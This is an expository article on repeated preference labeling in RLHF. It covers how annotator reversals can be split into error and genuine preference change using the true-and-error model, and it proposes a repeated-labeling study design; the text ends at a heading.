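# Repeated labeling of preference comparisons: telling annotator error from changing preferences

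## What can it mean when an annotator reverses a preference label?

Repeated labeling of preference comparisons means showing one person the same pair of AI responses more than once and recording which response she picks each time. The pairs come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train language models on human judgments of their outputs. Developers use these judgments because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. They rarely ask the same person about the same pair twice. When researchers do, a fair number of the answers change. The person may have made a mistake, or she may have come to prefer the other response.

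### How comparisons train a reward model

In a comparison query, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator's choice of A is the label.

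People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, which is much of the appeal of having them compare responses. But the label is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong. Interfaces also differ in what they let an annotator express. A common one offers five points, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to favor one response. Developers often reduce these ratings to A or B before training, which discards any hesitation the annotator expressed.

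A reward model is a model trained on these labels to give each response a score. Developers use the scores to select outputs, or to train a language model toward responses that score higher. The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator picks A over B. This probability depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change it. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1, and about 95% when A leads by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

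The formula allows for inconsistent labels by giving an annotator a probability below one half of picking the lower-scoring response, but it does not explain why she picks it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it yields a simple training loss.

### One annotator, two answers

Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a friend that you cannot come to her wedding. Response A is short and direct, and response B is longer and warmer. An annotator picks A on Monday. On Thursday she sees the same comparison again, with no sign of her earlier choice, and picks B.

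Annotators commonly reverse preference labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like responses that draw on their personal history, had ten participants judge the same stored pairs again after three days. They favored the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). For the wedding query, the dataset records only an A and a B, and several quite different explanations fit those labels.

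An annotator who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday may have made an error. She may have preferred A both times but, on Thursday, skimmed past a sentence, mixed up the two columns or clicked the wrong button. In *MARTER*, a paper from the psychology of risky choice, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) say an error occurs when a person misreads or misremembers information, combines it wrongly or presses the wrong button. The error could also have happened on Monday, in which case she preferred B both times, and the two labels alone don't show which one is wrong.

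The annotator may also have changed her mind. For example, a friend may have sent her a curt refusal between the two labels, so that she now cares more about warmth. Both labels would then have been accurate when she gave them. For Birnbaum and Wan, a true change of preference happens when a person changes how she evaluates, weighs or combines the information in front of her. Research in their field offers some evidence for such changes, because people reverse fewer choices between two blocks of trials close together in time than between two blocks far apart. Independent errors at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, although memory of earlier answers might contribute to it.

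The annotator may also see the two responses as nearly equal, so that a passing mood is enough to tip her choice. Near-ties fit the Bradley-Terry formula most naturally, as score gaps close to zero. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants picked the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called a response "slightly" better, and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it "much" better. The difference is in the direction we would expect from near-ties, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Near-ties also don't explain well why a quarter of the "much better" judgments were not repeated.

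An annotator may split her picks about evenly between two responses even when one is much better by her own standards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" and distinguishes them from near-ties, which are "hard because close". She would care a good deal about the hidden difference if she saw it, but finding it takes effort. For example, a fluent answer may contain a subtle falsehood that she would have to check a source to notice.

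Finally, the annotator may have had no preference at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain them too. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A change in values seems unlikely to explain those scores. In a near-tie, by contrast, the annotator has weighed the responses and found them about equally good, so a clear improvement to either one should decide her choice.

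A less clear case falls between a changed preference and an absent one, when people form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. That is plausible, but they inferred it largely from the content of the exchange and concede that such classification takes judgment. The PRISM examples are also ratings of single responses, so they illustrate what a reversal can mean in comparison queries but don't show how common each possibility is.

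### Fixing the terms

Everyday words like "inconsistent" run these cases together. Research on choice has a tighter vocabulary, which carries over to labeling as follows.

- A *session* is one sitting of labeling, within which the annotator's true preferences are assumed to stay fixed. The choice literature calls it a block.
- A *true preference* is the response the annotator favors during a session, apart from any slip in reporting it.
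- An *error* is a label that contradicts her true preference at that moment.
- A *change* is a difference between her true preferences on the same query in two sessions.
- A *replicate* is a second presentation of the same comparison query to the same annotator, and a *reversal* is a pair of replicates on which she chose different responses.

A preference is "true" here if the annotator sincerely holds it, even if it is unwise or mistaken. If an annotator sincerely favors a flattering falsehood, labels that match this preference contain no error in the sense above. Usage also varies a little between fields. Birnbaum and Wan use "replications" only for copies within one session and "repetitions" for copies in different sessions, since a person can learn something between sessions.

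Whether a reversal counts as an error depends partly on whether preferences are assumed to stay fixed within a session. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, attribute reversals within a block to random error but allow true preferences to differ between blocks. Other theorists reject this assumption. In a 2011 article in *Psychological Review*, Birnbaum contrasted his approach with a rival one in which the decision maker draws a new preference at each choice, so a reversal within ten minutes need not be a mistake. The term "error" also fits poorly when the options are nearly tied or the annotator has no preference, because there is then little or nothing to misreport.

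### Disagreement with others and disagreement with oneself

Developers mostly measure consistency between annotators, rather than whether one annotator gives the same label twice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, the figure was 72%, compared with the 50% expected if an annotator chose at random.

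The missing 28% or so may not all be noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in preference datasets and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified prompts and differences of taste in response style. People who disagree for those reasons may each choose the same response every time. Measuring agreement between annotators can't establish whether they do, as a little arithmetic shows.

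Annotators can agree with each other at the same rate whether their individual labels are fixed or random. If three quarters of a large pool of annotators choose A on a query, two annotators drawn at random give the same label with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. This could happen because 75% of the pool always choose A and 25% always choose B, in which case every annotator who labels the query again repeats her own label. It could also happen because every annotator picks A with probability 75%, independently each time, in which case each agrees with herself only 62.5% of the time. Self-agreement can even be lower than agreement with others. If everybody favored A on Monday and B on Thursday, annotators would agree perfectly on both days, but none would repeat her Monday label on Thursday.

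So the InstructGPT figure doesn't show how often annotators contradict themselves. Measuring that requires the same annotator to label the same comparison more than once, and few researchers collect such repeat labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators agreed with themselves.

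They also propose comparing how often annotators agree with one another and how often each agrees with their own earlier labels. If annotators disagree with one another but each is consistent, the labels probably reflect different points of view. If they disagree with both one another and their own earlier labels, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless. High agreement between people who do not agree with themselves should be rare, and would point to systematic errors or a shift of values across the whole population. To test this, 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 contested items from each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labeled them again two weeks later. They matched one another 66.7% of the time and themselves 74.2% of the time. But when experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications did not correspond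 to the agreement figures, and the experts had trouble agreeing with each other. The scheme is a sensible way to sort items initially, but its only test does not support using it to diagnose why labels differ.

Some annotators are consistent with themselves but differ from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Different annotators' overall ratings of the same pair were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time. When annotators rated a pair again later in the same round, with the responses swapped, all 24 overall ratings were within one point of their first. These were similarity judgments with very few repeats and a short delay, so they are weak evidence of how stable preferences are over days.

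*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of which actions by robots and similar agents people find appropriate, has participants answer 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice. It treats differences between participants as preference and instability within a participant as annotation noise. This keeps minority tastes from being averaged away, but it also counts a participant's change of mind as noise.

### Why one label per person is not enough

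A larger dataset does not help if it holds only one label per annotator and query. Suppose 100 annotators label the wedding query once each, 75 for A and 25 for B. All of the following produce that split:

- Everyone truly prefers A, and each label has a 25% chance of being an error.
- Nobody makes errors, and each annotator prefers A 75% of the time, depending on the day.
- Nobody makes errors or ever changes her mind, and 75 of the 100 people prefer A.
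- A has a modest score advantage of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, since σ(1.1) is roughly 0.75.
- Half the annotators firmly prefer A, and the other half have no preference and pick at random.

Mixtures work too. Write *q* for the probability that an annotator's true preference is A when she gives the label, and *e* for the error rate, the probability that a label contradicts the true preference. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the expected share of A labels is

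$$P(\text{label A}) = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, *q* and the error rate *e*. An error rate of 10% with *q* at about 81% gives 75%, and so does an error rate of 19% with *q* at about 90%. With a million labels, we could estimate the 75% very precisely, but we still couldn't determine *q* or *e*.

Xing proves a related result for attention. In his model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value times the annotator's attention, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. A 75/25 split could come from a difference of 1.1 at full attention, a difference of 11 at one-tenth attention, or two equally good responses and a default that favors one of them. For any set of values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly, so training a larger reward model on the same labels doesn't remove the ambiguity.

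Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts can be said to weakly prefer A, and that training on this preference can be defensible. They object that the same percentage may come from people with no preference, or from a feature the reward model should not learn, such as presentation order.

Repeated labels show whether each person chose A twice, B twice, or one of each. Populations with the same overall 75/25 split between A and B can differ sharply in these patterns. The true-and-error model allows for both wrong labels and preferences that change between sessions, and it uses the patterns to estimate the two separately.

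Annotator errors and changed preferences call for opposite treatment. An error is a fault in the measurement, and a developer who could find it would remove it. A changed preference is information about the person, and deleting either label as noise loses part of it. Developers already choose between these treatments, usually without the evidence to choose well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* set aside the "slightly better" judgments because people repeated them so unreliably. This loses nothing if the judgments were errors, but it discards real information if the responses were close to equal. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting works well against independent errors, but it also discards the label of an annotator who sincerely disagreed with the other two.

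## How does the true-and-error model separate error from change?

The true-and-error model uses reversals within one session to measure error. If errors were the only source of reversals, an annotator would reverse her choices about as often within a session as between two sessions. When she reverses them more often between sessions, the model attributes the excess to changed preferences.

The model assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a session and that errors on the two copies of a query are independent. Independence fails if the annotator remembers her first label and repeats it. The model also assumes that the error rate *e* is below one half, because otherwise an annotator who prefers A and usually reports it correctly would look the same as one who prefers B and usually reports it wrongly. Error rates may differ between queries, since two long technical answers are easier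 to misread than two short greetings.

### One query, shown twice in a session

Suppose the wedding query appears twice in one session, and let *p* be the probability that the annotator truly prefers A. She can label both copies A in two ways. Either she prefers A and makes no error, or she prefers B and makes two errors:

$$P(AA) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

To label the first copy A and the second B, she must make exactly one error. It falls on the second copy if she prefers A and on the first if she prefers B:

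$$P(AB) = p(1-e)e + (1-p)e(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

The probability of B followed by A is the same. Here *p* has dropped out, because a reversal takes exactly one error whichever response she prefers. The within-session reversal rate therefore depends only on the error rate, and we can solve for it:

$$d_w = 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d_w}}{2}$$

With *e* in hand, the first equation gives *p* as well, since it rearranges to *p* = (P(AA) − *e*²)/(1 − 2*e*).

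Having each annotator label the query twice in a session resolves the ambiguity in the 75/25 split, which error rates of 10% and 19% fitted equally well when each annotator gave one label. An error rate of 10% produces reversals in 18% of replicate pairs, while an error rate of 19% produces them in about 31%.

Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate the difference with two invented participants, Jane and Joe, who each complete 20 blocks of choices between gambles. Every block contains two versions of a choice in which one gamble is objectively worse, because its chance of paying at least a given amount is never higher than the other gamble's and is lower for some amounts. Jane picks the worse gamble in 13 of these 40 choices and Joe in 12, so they look about equally irrational.

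But Jane reverses herself in 9 of the 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. With that much error, she would pick the worse gamble both times in about 2.3 blocks even if she never truly preferred it. She does so in 2, so all of her bad choices could be errors. Joe reverses himself in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 11%, so he should almost never make two errors in the same block. Yet he picks the worse gamble both times in 4 blocks, which suggests that he truly preferred it in about 24% of blocks.

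Data can also contradict the model, which predicts that reversals from A to B are as common as reversals from B to A, and that the two together make up less than half of all replicate pairs. Another of Birnbaum and Bahra's invented participants, Jake, has 14 reversals of one kind and 2 of the other in 20 blocks. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would have a probability of about 0.002. Learning something partway through the session could cause such a pattern, and so could a habit of choosing whatever is on the left, if the second copy always swaps the two sides.

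### Adding a second session

Now take one label from each of two sessions. Write *c* for the change rate, the probability that the annotator's true preference on a query differs between them. If it has not changed, the labels differ only when she makes exactly one error, which has probability *d_w*. If it has changed, the labels differ unless exactly one error hides the change, so the probability is 1 − *d_w*. Combining the two cases gives the between-session reversal rate:

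$$d_b = (1-c)d_w + c(1-d_w) = d_w + c(1-2d_w)$$

Solving for the change rate,

$$c = \frac{d_b-d_w}{1-2d_w}$$

For example, suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels within a session and 18% between sessions. The error rate is then about 5.3% and the change rate is 10%. Subtracting 10% from 18% would give a change rate of 8%, which is too low because errors hide some of the changes. A developer with only the between-session figure could not separate error from change. Treating all the between-session reversals as error would give an error rate of 10%, nearly twice the correct rate, and treating them all as change would give a change rate of 18%.

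These rates don't show which labels are errors. Out of 1,000 queries in this example, the annotator changes her mind on 100, and her labels reverse on 90 of those. Her labels also reverse through error on 90 of the 900 queries where her preference stays the same. So when her labels differ between sessions, there is a 50% chance that she changed her mind.

Two copies of a query in each session are far more informative about individual queries. Suppose she chooses A twice in one session and B twice in the other. If her preference has not changed, she must have made two errors in the same session, which happens for only 0.5% of unchanged queries. If it has changed, she produces this pattern about 80% of the time. So even though only a tenth of preferences change, her preference has changed on about 95% of the queries with this pattern.

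Frequent errors make changes hard to detect. At an error rate of 30%, annotators reverse 42% of labels within a session, and a change rate of 10% would make the reversal rate between sessions only 1.6 percentage points higher.

### When error rates differ

These formulas assume the same error rate for both true preferences, which may be wrong. Suppose response A is better because of a correct fact buried in a long paragraph, while response B has an obviously friendly tone. An annotator who prefers A might err more often than one who prefers B. Comparing A-to-B with B-to-A reversals would not reveal this difference, because an annotator with either preference is equally likely to err on the first copy or the second.

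With two or more queries, researchers can fit versions of the model that allow unequal error rates. Lee (2018), in *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, did this for 107 people who each answered two gamble problems twice. He gave six models equal prior probability. After fitting the data, the probability was about 0.51 for the model with a single error rate and 0.35 for the model with a separate error rate for each preference on each problem. He considers this difference far too small to choose between them.

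Unequal error rates do not always distort the estimated change rate much. If annotators who prefer A make errors 2% of the time and those who prefer B make errors 20% of the time, with equal numbers of each and a true change rate of 10%, the simple formula gives a change rate of 9.5%.

Pooling very different queries can do more harm. Suppose half the queries are clear, with 2% reversals within a session and no changes of preference. The other half are close calls, with 40% reversals within a session and a change rate of 30%. The average change rate is 15%, but the pooled reversal rates are 21% within sessions and 24% between them, so the formula gives a change rate of only about 5%. It misses most of the changes because the errors are concentrated on the same queries. Estimating the rates separately for different kinds of queries would avoid this.

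### If preferences are drawn afresh each time

In a random-preference model, the annotator draws a preference at each choice and reports it without error. If she draws A with probability *q* every time, two of her labels differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), whether she gives them ten minutes or a week apart. The model therefore predicts equal reversal rates within and between sessions. The true-and-error model predicts more reversals between sessions than within them whenever some preferences have changed.

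However, equal reversal rates would not show that the random-preference model is right. An annotator who always prefers A but errs 25% of the time produces 37.5% reversals at any interval, and so does one who never errs but draws a preference for A with probability 75%. Birnbaum (2011) makes the same point in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* with invented data on three choices, for which one fixed set of preferences with errors makes exactly the same predictions as random draws without errors.

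Birnbaum and Wan distinguish four ways in which preferences might behave over time. The reversal rates can separate some of them:

| True preferences | Reversals within and between sessions | Effect of a longer gap between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed throughout, with errors | Equal | None |
| Drawn afresh at each choice | Equal | None |
| Drawn afresh for each session, with errors | More between sessions | None |
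| Drifting gradually, with errors | More between sessions | More reversals |

Another reason to think people make errors is that some choose the worse of two gambles. Birnbaum's example is a choice between a coin flip for $95 or $12 and a coin flip for $84 or $10. If a person reverses herself 18% of the time, the true-and-error model implies an error rate of 10%, so she could choose the worse gamble 10% of the time without ever preferring it. Under a model without errors, each of those choices reflects a real preference for less money. This is a good argument against the pure random-preference model, but adding errors to the random draws could answer it.

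Birnbaum also reanalyzed an experiment in which 327 people made ten choices between gambles twice each. On one choice, 71 people reversed their answer, compared with about 146 expected if everyone had chosen independently each time with the same probability. The true-and-error model fitted all ten choices acceptably, with error rates between 4% and 13%, while a model of independent choices fitted none. But lasting differences between people would also produce this result, since someone who likes safe gambles will tend to choose them both times. The experiment therefore can't be used to determine whether any one person draws her preferences afresh, which would require repeated choices by the same person over many blocks.

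### Queries that reverse together

An annotator who has come to care more about warmth will probably reverse her labels on more than the wedding query. The others may include a condolence note, a rejection letter and other queries where she chooses between a warm response and a brief one. Independent errors don't cluster in this way. If her preferences had not changed and each label independently had a 10% chance of reversing, the probability that her labels on five related queries all reversed would be 1 in 100,000.

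Birnbaum describes a hypothetical person whose ranking of five gambles depends on a single parameter, which determines how she weighs probabilities. When the parameter drifts from 0.7 to 0.6, two of her ten pairwise preferences reverse. By 0.5 eight have reversed, and by 0.4 all ten have. A gradual change in one parameter can thus cause many preferences to reverse close together.

In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) observed complete reversals like this in students choosing between gambles that traded one advantage against another. One set of five gambles ran from an even chance of $84 or $24 to an even chance of $100 or $8. All five are worth $54 on average, so a change in someone's taste for risk could reverse all ten choices among them. Each block contained the ten choices twice, with the sides swapped the second time. Participants completed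 up to 20 blocks over two sittings a week apart, so a block was much shorter than a sitting.

In the first experiment, 10 of 51 participants had at least one pair of blocks in which they were perfectly consistent within each block but reversed all 20 choices from one block to the other. Seven of 43 participants did in the second experiment, but only one of 42 did in the third, which mixed all the sets of gambles together in longer blocks. The three experiments produced 410 such pairs, many of them from the same people.

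Participant 134 reversed their rankings of all three sets of gambles. At the end of the first sitting, all 60 choices in a round of three sets fitted perfect rankings. During the second sitting, the ranking of one set reversed. The other two reversed later, after one inconsistent round. In those two sets, the participant now favored the gambles with the larger top prize. This looks much more like a new attitude to risk than like 40 separate errors.

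These cases are very hard to reconcile with independent and identically distributed (iid) choices, meaning that each answer to a given choice has the same probability every time and does not depend on any other answer. Under that assumption, two answers to the same choice differ at most half the time, so the probability that all 20 answers differ between two given blocks is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The first experiment had at most about 29,000 pairs of blocks, so we would not expect even one complete reversal by chance. The reversals are equally strong evidence against a fixed preference with independent errors, because that also makes the choices iid.

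Annotators may show less dramatic patterns. Birnbaum and Bahra built each set of gambles around a single trade-off, whereas two AI responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Most of the instability in the gambling experiments was also milder. In the first experiment, participants agreed with themselves 86% of the time within a block and 80% between blocks. By the formulas above, these averages give an error rate and a change rate of about 8% each. The third experiment's averages, 77% and 75%, give an error rate of about 13% and a change rate of about 4%. These estimates are rough because they pool people and choices that probably had different error rates.

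### The dispute over independence

Complete reversals are rare, so much of the argument over independence has been about subtler data. Michel Regenwetter, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues analyzed the choices of 18 people, assuming that each person's repeated answers were iid. Each participant made 800 choices in one sitting and saw each of the main pairs of gambles 20 times.

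In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) challenged this assumption by reanalyzing a third of the data. He compared every pair of repetitions of a set of ten choices and counted how many answers had reversed. If preferences change together, some pairs of repetitions should differ on many choices and others on hardly any, so his first test checks whether the variance of these counts is unusually large. His second test checks whether the counts depend on how far apart the repetitions are. He estimated what chance alone would produce by shuffling each person's answers to the same choice across repetitions. Eight of the 18 people deviated significantly from independence on at least one test.

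Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the independence assumption in *Reply*. They applied an older test, which counts how often a person's answer to one choice switches from one presentation to the next. The test rejected independence in about 3% of 540 cases, no more than expected by chance. They also used simulations to show that the false-positive rates of Birnbaum's tests do not exactly match the nominal rates. When they ran his tests on the other two thirds of the data, no participant showed significant deviations in all three sets of gambles, even though the experiment alternated between the sets throughout.

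These objections are weaker than they look. The older test examines one choice at a time, so it cannot detect a person who adopts a whole new set of preferences for each repetition. Her answers to any single choice would look like independent draws, and the dependence would appear only across several choices. In Cha and colleagues' own simulations, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had actual rates between 4.2% and 6.4%. Deviations were common in every set of gambles. Over the 54 combinations of person and set, the variance test was significant 14 times and the correlation test 15 times, while chance would produce about three of each.

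According to Birnbaum and Wan, a further reply by Birnbaum in 2013 found that 10 of the 18 people violated independence on the variance test. For 17 of the 18, reversals were more common between repetitions that were further apart, significantly so for nine. Birnbaum and Wan also ran the tests on simulated people with 20 sessions each. Neither test flagged any of the 20 whose choices were iid. When preferences drifted, the variance test flagged between 7 and 17 out of 20, depending on the simulation. Because the test misses so many cases, a participant might fail it on one set of gambles and pass it on another.

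Cha and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticize the use of blocks. If preferences can change at any moment, a theorist can explain any data without assuming any errors, by saying people always preferred what they chose. The true-and-error model avoids this only because the researcher decides when preferences may change, but participants don't know where one block ends and the next begins. In Regenwetter's experiment, some pairs of gambles appeared for the second time before others had appeared once.

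The start and end of a sitting are less arbitrary boundaries for annotators, but preferences may still fluctuate within a sitting. Participant 134, for example, changed rankings partway through one. The formulas require that preferences change, but only between sessions. The evidence against iid choices suggests that people's preferences do change, but it doesn't show that they stay fixed until a session ends.

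### Following a single annotator

In many applications of the model, researchers test a large group of people in one session each, so *p* is the share of people who prefer A and there is no change rate to estimate. In the individual version, they test one person over many sessions, and *p* is the share of her sessions in which she prefers A.

The true-and-error model can distinguish between annotators whom a Bradley-Terry model would treat alike. Schramm (2020) points out in *The individual true and error model* that the two models do not translate directly into each other. Two options that are close in value in a Bradley-Terry model may appear in the true-and-error model as a preference that keeps changing between sessions or as a high error rate, depending on when the reversals happen. One annotator might choose A in 75% of her labels because she firmly prefers it in three sessions out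 of four, and another because she always prefers it but often makes errors. Telling them apart takes a lot of data from each person, although Schramm's simulations show that estimates improve considerably when the analysis also uses other people's answers.

The individual version does not by itself describe the order in which preferences change. An annotator who prefers A for ten sessions and then B for ten has the same *p* as one who keeps switching back and forth. Birnbaum and Wan therefore add a Markov process, in which the probability of each preference in the next session depends on the current one. In the simplest case, an annotator has the same probability *s* of switching between A and B from any session to the next. Her change rate over *k* sessions is then

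$$c_k = \frac{1-(1-2s)^k}{2}$$

If *s* is 10%, the change rate is 10% between neighboring sessions but about 45% between sessions ten apart. If 10% of repeated judgments within a session are reversed, the reversal rate is 18% between neighboring sessions and about 46% between sessions ten apart. Two studies of the same annotator could therefore report very different change rates just because the sessions were further apart in one study.

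## How should a repeated-labeling study of annotators be designed?

To separate error from change, researchers need each annotator to repeat some comparisons within a session and some between sessions. Studies of other kinds of choice have collected both types of repeat. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave students 12 choices between gambles twice in each of 30 short sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and showed six of the scenarios twice in each session of 60.

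A similar layout should work for comparisons of AI responses. Suppose 40 annotators each complete three sessions of 50 comparisons, at about a minute per comparison. The protocol could be as follows:

- Ten queries appear twice in every session. The other 30 comparisons are 28 new queries and two check items in which one response is obviously better.
- At least 20 other comparisons separate the two copies of a query.
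- The responses swap sides between the first copy and the second. A coin flip decides which side response A starts on, and that order stays the same in later sessions.
- The interface never shows earlier labels.
- Annotators must pick A or B, and then say whether it is much better, slightly better or barely better.
- The second session takes place three days after the first, and the third two weeks after the second.

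Each annotator labels ten queries twice in each of three sessions, which gives 30 within-session replicate pairs per annotator and 1,200 in all. The new queries separate the two copies of each repeated query, and the labels on the new queries are ordinary training data.

### Repeats within sessions, between sessions, or both

Researchers need the reversal rates both within and between sessions to calculate a change rate. In the earlier example, rates of 10% within sessions and 18% between them gave a change rate of 10%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeats between sessions only. After three days, participants did not favor the same response in 24 of 75 cases. If all 24 were reversals, the reversal rate was 32%. An error rate of 20% with no changed preferences would explain that figure as well as a change rate of 32% with no errors. A few repeats within the first session would have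 considerably narrowed the range of possible change rates.

A study that repeats comparisons only within a session is cheaper because annotators don't have to return, and it is enough for a developer who only wants to know how often they make errors. But it estimates the error rate from repeated comparisons shown close together, when annotators are most likely to remember what they chose.

### Memory of the first label

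Suppose annotators answer 30% of second copies by recalling their first label and repeating it. Those pairs never contain a reversal, so a true within-session reversal rate of 10% appears as 7%. If the rate between sessions is 18%, the estimated change rate becomes

$$\hat c = \frac{0.18-0.07}{1-2(0.07)} \approx 0.13$$

although the true rate is 0.10. The estimated error rate falls from 5.3% to 3.6%. Memory can even create the appearance of change where there is none. If preferences never changed and both reversal rates were really 10%, the same amount of recall would give an estimated change rate of 3.5%.

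To measure how much survey respondents remember, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier, and 60% did. Many of them could have done so by guessing or because they still held the same opinion. The researchers therefore compared the accuracy of people who said they remembered their answer with that of people who said they did not, and attributed the difference to memory. They estimated that 17% of respondents reproduced their answer because they remembered it. If annotators copied 17% of their second labels, the estimated change rate in our example would be about 11.6% instead of 10%.

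Annotators might copy more or fewer labels than this. A pair of written responses can be more distinctive than a survey question, and an annotator only has to remember A or B. But a person who remembers her first label may still judge the responses afresh. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 1990 Dutch study in which van Meurs and Saris also found that people remember extreme answers best. Annotators would probably repeat their strongest preferences anyway, so remembering those would hide few reversals.

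The Dutch study suggests placing queries on similar topics between the copies. Memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes, or roughly 70 questions, when the intervening questions were on similar topics, but took 80 minutes to disappear when they were on other topics. So if the repeated query is about declining a wedding invitation, the queries between the copies should include other awkward personal messages. But spacing may not be enough. Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in memory at longer intervals within their survey, and a one-minute task of judging whether sentences were grammatical did not reduce recall either.

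A labeling study should therefore measure memory as well as try to prevent it. At the end of the last session, researchers could show annotators a few queries that appeared only once, early in that session. They would ask annotators whether they remember their label, then ask them to reproduce it. If the answers suggest that annotators copied a share *m* of second labels, dividing the within-session reversal rate by 1 − *m* corrects for the copying. For example, if the observed rate is 7% and *m* = 0.3, the corrected rate is 10%. Annotators may remember a label without copying it, so it would be sensible to report the change rate for a range of values of *m*, starting at zero.

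### Swapped sides and tired annotators

Swapping the sides of the two responses in the second copy of a comparison helps reveal annotators who always choose the same side. An annotator who always chooses the left response will agree with herself every time if the sides stay the same, but never if they are swapped. An annotator who chooses at random will agree with herself half the time either way.

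Milder habits are more common. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that annotators may be more impressed by the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing annotators the same pair in both orders would distinguish these explanations.

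*PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of language models in ten Indian languages, duplicated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the responses swapped. The human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, which is good evidence against a large position bias. But each verdict was the majority vote of three people, so the figure doesn't show how often individual annotators contradict themselves.

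Swapping sides can distort the estimated change rate if the compared labels have opposite sides more often within sessions than between them. In the protocol above, the two copies within a session always have opposite sides. If we pick one label at random from each of two sessions, the sides are opposite only half the time. Suppose 5% of annotators always press left, while the others reverse 10% of labels within sessions and 18% between them. The overall reversal rates would be 14.5% within sessions and 19.6% between them, and the estimated change rate would be only 7%. Using only between-session pairs with opposite sides raises the estimate to about 11%, which is closer to the true rate.

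Fatigue causes a similar problem, since the second copy always comes later in the session. Suppose annotators make errors on 3% of first copies and 12% of second copies, and their true change rate between sessions is 10%. They would reverse 14.3% of labels within a session. Between the first copies in two sessions, they would reverse 14.7%, because they were fresh both times. A researcher who used the within-session rate to correct for error would estimate a change rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

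Comparing the first copy in one session with the second copy in another solves both problems. Each query keeps its order across sessions, so these two copies show the responses on opposite sides, and one comes early and the other late, just like the two copies within a session. In the fatigue example, this gives a reversal rate of 21.4% between sessions and recovers the 10% change rate exactly.

### Careless annotators

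Some participants will not be trying. Birnbaum excluded two of his 24 students, who made the same choice on only 51% and 54% of repeated items within a session and picked the obviously worse gamble about half the time on check items. Median agreement among the remaining 22 was 90%.

However, check items alone would have misled him. Five of the remaining students picked the worse gamble on more than half of the check items, and two of these did so every time, even though they made the same choice on 99% of replicates. They seem to have followed a rule of always choosing the gamble with the smaller range of prizes. An annotator who always picks the shorter response might fail check items in the same way, despite paying attention and having a stable preference.

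Excluding annotators just for reversing many labels is risky because the study estimates error from within-session reversals. Removing everyone with a high rate of these reversals lowers the estimated error rate and raises the estimated rate of preference change. A reasonable rule, fixed before data collection, would be to exclude only annotators who score close to chance on both replicates and check items.

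### Ties

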